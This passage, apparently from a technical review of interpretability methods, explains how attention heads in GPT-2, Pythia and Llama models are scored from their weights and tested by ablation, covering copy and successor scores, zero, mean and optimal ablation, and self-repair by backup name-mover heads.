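The earlier comparison of the name movers' attention with their output, which gave a correlation above 0.81, tests the same claim on real activations. It uses each head's actual attention and stream from the run, whereas the copy score assumes full attention and uses the stream after the first MLP. But the comparison covers only the two names in each prompt, so only the copy score tests whether a name outranks the rest of the vocabulary.

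### An example with three names

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers and the vocabulary contains only three names. After the first MLP, the stream is $(1,0,0)$ at "Mary", $(0,1,0)$ at "John" and $(0,0,1)$ at "Alice". The head's OV matrix is

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so attending to "Mary" makes the head write $(2,1,0)$. The unembedding vectors are $(1,0,0)$ for "Mary", $(0,1,0)$ for "John" and $(2,2,3)$ for "Alice". Leaving out layer normalisation, the score for "Mary" is $2\cdot1 + 1\cdot0 + 0\cdot0 = 2$ and the score for "Alice" is $2\cdot2 + 1\cdot2 + 0\cdot3 = 6$. The full table is:

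| Name the head attends to | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" | Score for "Alice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| John | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 6 |

"Alice" comes first in every row because its unembedding vector has length $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$, compared with 1 for the other two, so almost any output gives it a high score. The copy score is one in three if only first place counts, but three in three if the first two places count. This is another reason to count several top places, although a vocabulary with more than a few tokens with such long unembedding vectors could still hide real copying.

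Dividing each unembedding vector by its length changes the score for "Alice" to about 1.46 in every row, and each name then ranks first in its own row. Comparing the rows also reveals the copying, because "Mary" and "John" each score highest when the head attends to them, while the score for "Alice" is the same whatever the head attends to. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" avoids the problem because it does not include the score for "Alice".

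Long vectors cause a similar problem on the input side, where a token with a long embedding gets large numbers throughout its row. Elhelo and Geva therefore rank input tokens by how much the OV matrix stretches their embeddings, $\lVert e_t W_{OV}\rVert / \lVert e_t\rVert$, and then take the highest scores in those tokens' rows. They compared the mappings selected this way with the largest entries of $M$ in GPT-2 XL. On average, only 1% of the mappings in the two sets combined appeared in both.

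### Successors and other relations

A head can output a different token from the one it reads. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, adapted the copy score to heads that help GPT-2 small continue sequences such as "1 2 3". They kept the procedure but counted a success when the number after the input was among the top five tokens. For the numbers 1 to 97, L9H1 had a successor score of 87%, compared with an average of 3% over all heads. It scored 91% on number words. Given "78", its top three tokens were "79", "80" and "81".

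The same head had a copy score of 59% on numerals. Both scores can be high because the top five can include both the number itself and its successor, so neither score alone identifies a head's main function. Lan and colleagues found that ablating L9H1 from their circuit lowered performance, measured by logit difference, by 35% for numerals and 28% for number words. In the larger Llama-2-7B they found a similar head, L20H17, with a successor score of 33% against an average of 0.46%. Ablating that head lowered performance by 57% on numerals.

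Elhelo and Geva generalised the test to any relation that consists of pairs of tokens, in a method they call MAPS. For a set $D_R$ of pairs $(s,t)$, such as countries and their capitals, the score of a head is

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\,\right],$$

where $M_s$ is the row for $s$. Pairing each name with itself and setting $k = 5$ gives something very close to the copy score. Elhelo and Geva were stricter in GPT-2, where a copied name had to come first. But they counted a head as implementing a relation once its score reached 15%.

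To check this low threshold, they applied it to random matrices with the same mean and spread as the trained ones. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. No random matrix passed in the other five models.

Researchers can also use MAPS to look for relations they haven't specified in advance. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens that the head stretches most, with the top five outputs for each, and asked it to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. For example, Pythia's L16H11 maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of the cases they checked. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o described a pattern that the annotators could not see.

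### Where the assumptions fail

The projection assumes that the head attends to only one position, but the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. A head that divides its attention writes a weighted average of rows. In the three-name example, attention of 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.4 on "John" gives "Mary" a score of 1.6 and "John" a score of 1.4, so "Mary" leads by 0.2 instead of 1. Attention to other tokens often matters less than its size suggests. Elhage and colleagues note that heads sometimes attend to a default token when they find nothing relevant, and that the vector they move from it is small.

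A second assumption is that the position holds only its own token. By layer 9, the stream at "Mary" also contains what nine layers of heads and MLPs have written there. Elhelo and Geva's validation separates the effects of these two assumptions. They put names into short prompts such as "This is a document about Mary", projected each head's actual output at the name onto the vocabulary, and measured how often the name ranked first. Across the heads of GPT-2 XL, this measure correlated at 0.97 with the score from the weights when they forced each head to attend only to the name, and at 0.70 when they let the heads attend freely.

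Replacing the bare embedding with the real stream therefore added little error, and most of the error came from attention. However, these prompts contain almost no information about the person named, so other text could alter the stream more. For names that span several tokens, the correlations were higher than for single-token names, or lower by at most 0.05, in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation.

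The choice of input vector also affects the result. Wang and colleagues started from the residual stream after the first MLP. Elhelo and Geva applied the first MLP to the embeddings in five of their six models, but left it out for Llama-3.1 70B because the results were better without it. The first MLP seems to be unusually important in GPT-2 small, where it is the only MLP needed for the IOI task. One likely reason is that GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. Without any layers in between, the model would make "Barack" as likely after "Obama" as "Obama" after "Barack", so an early layer has to change the input vectors.

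Wang and colleagues took the residual stream from a real run, so it also included the outputs of the layer 0 heads. At the second "John", these outputs could include a signal that the name is a repeat. For heads in layer 0, the starting point has to be the embedding, because these heads run before the first MLP.

Layer normalisation makes copy scores unreliable as measures of a head's strength. The model normalises the sum of all 157 vectors in the final stream, but the copy score normalises one head's output alone. This rescales weak and strong outputs to the same size, so two heads can have the same copy score even if one writes a vector a hundred times longer than the other. The normalisation also adds a learned constant vector, which shifts each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the input. In a real run, the model adds this constant once to the whole stream, not once for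 each head. Elhage and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving out normalisation, but their numbers then have no fixed scale either.

### Heads with high scores that the model may not use

Elhelo and Geva's scores for GPT-2 small identified all three name movers as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. They also identified 21 other heads as name copiers, of which six were backup name movers and 15 had no name-moving role in the IOI circuit. When Elhelo and Geva restricted the attention of the 15 heads to the name, the heads' outputs correlated with their scores at 0.94. These heads copy names when they attend to them, but they may attend elsewhere on IOI prompts.

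L8H11, for example, has a name-copying score of 0.88 when computed from its weights. In real runs, its output ranked the name first for 23% of names in "This is a document about …", but for 92% when the prompt listed names and repeated each one after an arrow. The weights are the same, so the difference comes from where the head attends. L8H11 is not part of the IOI circuit, but García-Carrasco and colleagues found it among the letter movers that complete acronyms, so a head outside the IOI circuit can still do related work in another task.

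Even a head that attends to the right token may not affect the answer. When Elhelo and Geva zeroed the highest-scoring heads at the last position, the effect varied widely between models and relations. The table compares it with the effect of removing as many random heads:

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before removal | Highest-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
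| GPT-2 XL, name copying | 133 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Pythia 6.9B, name copying | 143 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, name copying | 70 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For name copying, the scores identify heads that are necessary as a group. For the last two relations, removing the highest-scoring heads did no damage. Other components may have supplied the answer, or the model may never have relied on these heads for the task. We can't tell which from the weights. Even the successful cases provide little evidence about single heads, because the set for GPT-2 XL contains more than a tenth of the model's heads.

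A low successor score can also mislead. Removing L9H1 lowered performance on continuing months ("January, February, March") by 43%, more than on numerals or number words, even though the head scores low on months because it does not promote the next one. Lan and colleagues noticed that the head responds to months with ranks, so its top tokens for "August" include "eighth" and "ninth". They also found that the right answer usually appears only after the MLP in layer 9, which runs just after this head. The head may therefore supply a rank that the MLP turns into a month, though this is a guess.

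### Heads that write for other heads

The S-Inhibition heads are a clearer case of output that affects the answer indirectly, by changing the name movers' queries. The projection cannot detect the position signal they carry, because that signal does not correspond to any token. Early heads are also hard to read this way. Elhelo and Geva's automatic method found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, but in only 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers.

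Changing the projection's input or output can help. Wang and colleagues suggested testing whether the duplicate token heads copy position embeddings, but did not have time to do so. Elhage and colleagues replaced the unembedding with a later head's QK matrix, which they multiplied by an earlier head's OV matrix. They used the size of the product, relative to the sizes of the two matrices, to measure how strongly the later head reads what the earlier one writes.

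Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strong directions can dominate this measure. They instead compare the 64-dimensional subspace that one head can write to with the one that another head's queries, keys or values read from. Their score is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

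where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. It is 64 for identical subspaces and averages about 5.3 for random ones in GPT-2 small. One of the highest scores between outputs and queries links the S-Inhibition head L8H10 to the name mover L9H6, a connection that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching.

Yamagiwa and colleagues validated the score mainly against the IOI labels, plus some previous token and induction heads they added. They ranked pairs of heads by score and used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 labelled heads. The new score averaged 0.395, compared with 0.265 for the older measure, but three other similarity measures did better for links between outputs and values. The score also missed some known connections, including those from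 the duplicate token and induction heads to the keys of the S-Inhibition heads. A large overlap shows that one head could read what another writes, but not what information passes between them.

In the same paper, Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the average of the unembedding vectors and scale each one to length 1 before projecting them onto a head's output subspace, which reduces the effect of long vectors. The tokens whose vectors keep the most length after projection are the ones most closely associated with the head. These are personal pronouns for L9H4 and punctuation such as "?" and "!" for L8H5, and they include many political words for the backup name mover L10H6.

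These lists carry less information than a row of $M$. Reversing the sign of a head's OV matrix leaves the subspace unchanged, so the method cannot distinguish a head that promotes a word from one that suppresses it. Yamagiwa and colleagues also looked at which tokens each head promoted on ordinary web text, but found no meaningful pattern because most passages were unrelated to the head's top tokens. They did not determine whether L10H6 makes political words more likely.

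## Zeroing one head: what is removed and what to compare it with

A head's weights show what it would write, but finding out whether the model depends on that output requires a test on the running model. The simplest such test sets the head's output to zero and measures how much worse the model does. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), Michel and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 and applied it to the 144 heads of the language model BERT. Most heads contributed little, and those with the highest average attention weights did not always matter most.

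Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined how much such a test can prove, using GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each of 200 prompts listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Huang started from existing code for zeroing heads, which turned out to remove the wrong thing.

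### Where to put the zeros

GPT-2's code computes a layer's output in one multiplication, although the result is a sum with one term for each head:

$$y = z\,W_O = \sum_{k=0}^{11} z^k\, W_O^k .$$

Here $z$ holds the results of all twelve heads, $z^k$ is the part from head $k$, and $W_O^k$ is that head's block of the output matrix. To remove only head $h$, an experimenter must set $z^h$ to zero before multiplying by the output matrix. The code that Huang audited multiplied first and then zeroed a slice of 64 numbers in $y$. Each of those numbers is a sum over all twelve heads, so the code removed a little of every head's output and left most of head $h$'s in place.

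A layer with two heads, each producing a single number, shows the difference. Suppose both heads produce 1, and the output matrix is

$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first head writes $(1,2)$, the second writes $(3,1)$, and the layer's output is $(4,3)$. Correctly removing the first head leaves $(3,1)$. Zeroing the first number of the output leaves $(0,3)$, which still contains the 2 from the first head and has lost the 3 from the second.

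Experimenters usually intercept a model's activations with a hook, a function they attach to one part of the network. To zero one head, the hook should be on the input of the output projection, where the heads are still separate. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which looks for heads with particular functions in several models, zeroes them there. It is easy to hook the attention layer's output by mistake, but that hook receives $y$, in which the heads are already combined.

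On the copying task, the effects from the faulty code were almost uncorrelated with those from the corrected code (0.057 across the 144 heads), and the five most important heads were entirely different. In DistilGPT2, a smaller, six-layer relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again did not overlap. The faulty code raises no error and still changes the logits, so its ranking looks normal. Huang therefore wrote automatic tests that check whether the hook zeroes exactly one head's slice of $z$ and whether the original output returns after the hook is removed.

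### Accuracy near 0% and near 100%

Huang also gave GPT-2 small 200 addition problems with numbers up to 20, to see whether the heads that matter for copying matter elsewhere. The model got 0.0% of the sums right and 99.5% of the copying prompts. Accuracy is a poor measure of damage on both tasks, because it cannot fall below 0% on the sums, and it falls on the copying prompts only when the damage is large enough to change the model's top prediction.

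The log-probability can rise or fall on both tasks. For copying, it averaged −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the right word. Removing a head could halve that to 22% without changing the accuracy, as long as no other word became more likely than the right one. For the sums, it averaged −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, and could still go lower. Huang used log-probability both to choose heads and to test them.

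### Other heads as a comparison

With the corrected code, Huang ranked the heads on half of the copying prompts and took the top five (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0). Huang used the other half only to measure the effect of these five. Using the same prompts for both steps would probably overstate the effect, because a head whose estimate happens to be too high is more likely to make the top five. Here the estimates contained little noise, and the two halves ranked the 144 heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.974).

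On the held-out half, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. To find out whether that is a lot, Huang compared it with two kinds of random sets, drawing 1,000 of each:

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average drop in log-probability | Range of the middle 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
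| Five random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The second comparison accounts for differences between layers in how much their heads matter. Three of the selected heads are in layer 0, so each layer-matched set contained three of the nine other heads in layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. No random set of either kind reached 0.412. All these figures are averages over removing one head at a time, and Huang never removed the five heads together.

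The number of random sets matters as much as how well they are matched. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001 with 1,000 sets and 0.048 with 20. A single random set is nearly useless when scores vary a lot between sets. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, steered the attention of 100 heads at a time towards the part of an image that showed either the right answer or a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two. Random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and 0.84, and none of the twelve sets of selected heads did reliably better. Two earlier studies of such heads had each compared their selection with only one random set.

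Drawing the random heads from the same layers can also make a comparison too strict or too noisy to be useful. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* reports that in the language model OLMo 1B, the five heads selected for continuing sequences such as days and numbers were all in layer 0, the first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. Ablating one random set from the same layer lowered it by 40.7 points, which made the selected heads look twice as important. But the average over ten random sets was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. In OLMo 1B, removing almost any five heads from layer 0 does severe damage. GPT-2 small seems less fragile, since Huang's layer-matched sets did little damage, although removing heads one at a time is also a gentler test.

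Matching by layer fails when a study selects most of the heads in a layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads at once from a reasoning model, and some late layers had too few unselected heads to form a control, so the control set had to include some of the selected ones. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also compares against removing every head in the affected layers. If removing a few heads does nearly as much damage as removing all the heads in a layer, those few must account for most of what the layer contributes to the task.

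The held-out prompts in Huang's study came from the same generator as the others, so they show that the effect survives a change of words but don't test whether it survives a change of format. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, separated their data more strictly. They studied why Pythia language models prefer the repeated name on IOI prompts during an early stage of training. They used one set of prompts to choose the responsible heads and another to rank them, then fixed the list before testing it on held-out names and sentence templates. Replacing the outputs of these heads raised the logit difference in all four models, by 0.180 to 0.804.

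### An effect that was not specific to copying

Even if removing these heads has a larger effect than removing others, the cause could still be general damage to the model. Huang therefore subtracted the heads' average effect on the sums from their average effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so removing the heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273 nats, two thirds as much as for copying. GPT-2 small can't add, so this drop probably reflects general damage to the model's predictions.

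About 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to a design in advance and repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, though ablating the five heads still hurt copying far more than ablating either kind of random set. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats that no random set matched.

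Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: a correlation, information decodable from an activation, an effect of an intervention, a contribution specific to the task, and a mechanistic role. The evidence for GPT-2 small reaches the third level. Huang does not claim that the five heads carry out the copying, and says that such a claim would need other evidence, such as activation patching.

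The list of heads supports this caution. Copying a word from an earlier repetition is the standard task for induction heads, yet none of the four induction heads in the IOI circuit is among the five heads listed. Other heads may compensate when an induction head is zeroed. L0H10 belongs to the circuit as a duplicate token head, but four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where zeroing a head can disrupt every later layer.

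### What a zero removes

Even in the right place, a zero removes more than the information a head carries about the prompt. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, write a head's output on a prompt $x$ as a constant part and a varying part,

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average output over some set of reference prompts. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces $h(x)$ with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$.

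Suppose that in one direction of the residual stream, a head writes 6 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. Only the difference between 6 and 4 carries information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces both values with their mean, 5, which changes the output by 1 on every prompt, while zeroing changes it by 6 or 4. After zeroing, later layers receive a 0, although they have never received anything below 4 from this head. If the model then fails, the missing information may not be the cause.

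In GPT-2, some of the constant part comes directly from the weights. Each head adds a learned bias $b_V$ to the values it reads, and because its attention weights sum to one, the bias contributes the same vector, $b_V W_O^h$, at every position of every prompt. Zeroing the head deletes that vector too.

Wang and colleagues decided against zeroing heads. They argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as if it were a bias. They also found that zeroing gave noisy results. With mean ablation, the model keeps the information that a head is writing some name but loses which name it is.

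The reference prompts determine what counts as constant, so Wang and colleagues averaged over the p_ABC prompts, in which no name repeats, and took a separate average for each template.

Averages can also fail when the prompts differ in length. If only one prompt has a twentieth token, the average at position 20 is that prompt's own activation, so mean ablation removes nothing there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) avoids this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

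### Resampled and optimal values

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt. In the example above, an output of 6 stays at 6 half the time and becomes 4 otherwise. The replacement is always a value that the head does produce, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. This is a serious drawback for a head that moves names, because the other prompt contains its own name. Dahiya and Blondin point out that a change in the model's preference could then come from the new name rather than the loss of the old one. They used averages over many pairs of names, in both orders, so that the replacement did not favour any single name.

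Li and Janson call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or as an input unlike any in its training data. Suppose a model chooses between "Mary" and "John" using only one head's output. Without any information from that head, the best it can do is give each name a probability of 50%, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If the head's output is replaced with its output on a prompt whose answer is "John", the model gives "John" a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite when the correct answer is "Mary".

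To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x,a)$ is its prediction with the head's output set to $a$, and $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two predictions differ. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, and the loss from random values is an average of the losses from constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. If the later layers were linear and the loss were a squared distance, the best constant would be the mean. In a real model, no formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

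They compared the methods on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. The last column gives the average loss.

| Replacement | What it removes | What remains | Output of 6 becomes | Average loss on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Constant and varying parts | Nothing | 0 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | Varying part | Whatever the reference prompts share | 5 | 0.0405 |
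| Resample | This prompt's varying part | Constant part, plus another prompt's varying part | 6 or 4 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | Varying part, and the constant part if another constant does less damage | The least damaging constant | Depends on later layers | 0.0035 |

For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zeroing and 33% of that under mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the rest of the loss to spoofing, so most of the loss under zeroing was an effect of the zero itself. The methods also rank the components' importance differently. When Li and Janson patched in activations from matched prompts with different names, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.907 with the one from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean ablation and resampling, and only 0.590 with the one from zeroing.

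Because the constant in optimal ablation is trained, it may activate a mechanism that the model has but does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this weakness for circuits but think models are unlikely to contain many such mechanisms.

In Li and Janson's results, the choice of reference prompts made little difference to the loss. Averages over prompts with unrelated names gave a mean loss of 0.0412, compared with 0.0405 for averages over the IOI prompts. Wang and colleagues may still be right to prefer p_ABC, because the loss covers the whole vocabulary and can hide a change in the preference between two names. Li and Janson also averaged by position without separating the templates.

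### When the choice matters

In some models, replacing a head's output with zeros has nearly the same effect as replacing it with its mean. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

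*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests an explanation. It ablated individual units rather than heads, and compared the damage from setting them to zero with the damage from setting them to their mean activations. In five models, including a Llama model, the two correlated at 0.988 or more, and the units' mean activations were close to zero. In GPT-2 the means were often far from zero, and the correlation was only 0.541. If the same holds for heads, GPT-2 is a bad model for using zeros alone. Huang names the use of zeros alone as a limitation. Some of the 0.412 nats may therefore come from the loss of the constant part.

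The choice of replacement value matters more when most of the model is replaced to test whether a circuit works alone. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing the parts identified as necessary with zeros, means or resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When the researchers kept only those parts and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

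Checking a second replacement takes little extra work. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zeros for its main experiments and then repeated them with means. When a study with resampling compares several runs, it also needs to keep the random draw fixed, since otherwise a difference between runs could come from the draw. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws the random value once for each head and keeps it in all runs.

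### The case for removing everything

Park and colleagues studied heads that become active when a model learns to reason at length. They chose to set heads to zero because they wanted to know how the model's scores on mathematics problems change when a group of these heads is completely off. Mean ablation needs reference prompts with matching positions, and they had no good ones, because answers to open-ended problems differ in length, content and stage of reasoning. When they tried mean ablation on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it could not separate five reasoning heads from five heads typical of the base model, since ablating either group lowered the score on one set of problems from about 60 to about 50.

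This is a fair argument for using zeros to test whether the heads can be deleted, but a weaker one for using them to learn what the heads do, since equal drops may mean that the two groups are equally important for those problems. Zeroing did separate the groups on the same problem set, but in the unexpected direction. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base model's heads.

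Zeroing a third group of heads, which Park and colleagues selected using trivia questions, brought the score to 0 on all four benchmarks. Those heads may do something that every task needs, or the model may need only their constant output. Mean ablation of the same heads could help distinguish these explanations, even with imperfect reference prompts. Park and colleagues interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal".

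## Removing the name movers and the backup heads that take over

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 with averages over the p_ABC prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 from a baseline of 3.56. Patching had shown that these three heads push the prediction directly towards "Mary", so removing them should have destroyed most of the model's preference for that name. Other parts of the model compensated for almost all of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair.

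### Eight heads that appeared after the knockout

Wang and colleagues repeated the path-patching search with the name movers knocked out, to find what had compensated for them. They found eight heads that had not stood out in the intact model and called them backup name movers.

Some of the eight backup heads behave much like the original name movers, while others also attend to "John" and promote both names. Elhelo and Geva, who scored the heads from their weights, classed only six of the eight as name copiers. Removing the name movers cannot change the outputs of L9H0 and L9H7, which run in parallel with L9H6 and L9H9 and before L10H0. It can change only the effect of those outputs, because the later layers and the final normalisation then process a different residual stream.

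*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a more detailed account of where the compensation comes from. The researchers zeroed the three name movers on IOI prompts built from a single template, on which the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. They calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after the removal.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
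|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Measured logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The heads' contributions do not add up to the last row because the MLPs and the embedding also contribute. The backup name movers replaced 44% of the lost contribution, and the other heads replaced slightly more. The usual explanation, that backups take over from the name movers, therefore accounts for less than half of the replacement.

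The other 133 heads include the two negative name movers, which probably account for part of the group's change because they have less to suppress once the name movers stop promoting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues, who analysed L10H7, attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to such suppression.

To test whether the answer depends on the backups' increased contribution, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups were free to respond, so their response supports the answer.

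Removing groups of heads supports the same conclusion. Zeroing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28 and zeroing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, but zeroing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. The effects of removing the eleven heads one at a time add up to only 0.67. About half of the original logit difference remained after all eleven were removed.

### Dropout as a possible cause

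Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads come from dropout, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, which can encourage a network to develop spare components.

McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, but testing that would require two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

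McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements, and compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The two were much less correlated than the researchers expected, because later attention layers compensated for the missing one. Late MLPs also compensated, by suppressing the model's favoured token less than they normally do.

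### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs for single heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. For each head of Pythia-1B, they first calculated its direct effect (DE) on the logit of the correct next token. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how that logit changed. They defined

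$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablation replaces the head's output with one that usually adds almost nothing, so the direct effect falls by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3 or so.

A head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. In several families of models, ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head. For L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the head's direct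 effect, even though the head had significant direct effects. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single, simple explanation.

They also speculate about why self-repair happens. Under the "iterative inference" hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the current prediction, so if an earlier improvement is missing, later layers have more left to correct. Self-repair would then be a side effect that doesn't require dropout or any components kept in reserve.

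### Repair by normalisation

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, which is odd because no attention layer or MLP comes after them. (In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel.) Only the final normalisation is left to compensate. It divides the stream by a number $\sigma$ proportional to the stream's length, so if an ablation shortens the stream, everything that remains in it counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the change for such a head as

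$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the value after the ablation and "logit" is the correct token's original logit, measured from the average over all tokens.

A small change in length can have a large effect on the logit. If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and ablation makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02, the first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalisation offsets more than half of the loss.

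Ablation usually shortens the stream because a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, while an output taken from unrelated text does not. Rushing and Nanda illustrate this with L11H2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, the ratio exceeded 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

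To estimate how much of the self-repair comes from normalisation, researchers ablated a head and froze the outputs of all later components, then compared the results when the normalisation factor could change and when it was frozen too. They attributed "possibly 30%" of the self-repair of direct effects to normalisation.

MLP neurons also produce part of the repair. Late MLPs partly erase what earlier components have written, so they erase less when a head's output is missing. Rushing and Nanda call this effect "anti-erasure". A few neurons produce most of it on any one prompt, but the neurons differ between prompts, which helps explain why the amount of repair is hard to predict.

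*GIM* (2025) identifies the softmax in attention as another source of compensation after an ablation. When attention to one position is removed, the softmax increases the weights on the others so that they still sum to one. Suppose a head gives 0.45 of its attention to each of two positions that carry the same information. If an ablation removes all attention to one of them, the other's share rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The two positions together had 0.90 before, so the head's output changes little even though it has lost one of them.

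### Removing the main heads first

Self-repair also makes it hard to find the backups. If the model predicts "Mary" as long as either of two heads works, removing one head at a time changes nothing, so both heads appear irrelevant, but removing both stops the model from predicting "Mary".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore ranks each head by how much its ablation effect grows once a set $S$ of main heads is gone:

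$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(d_u^{S}) - \mathcal{E}(d_u).$$

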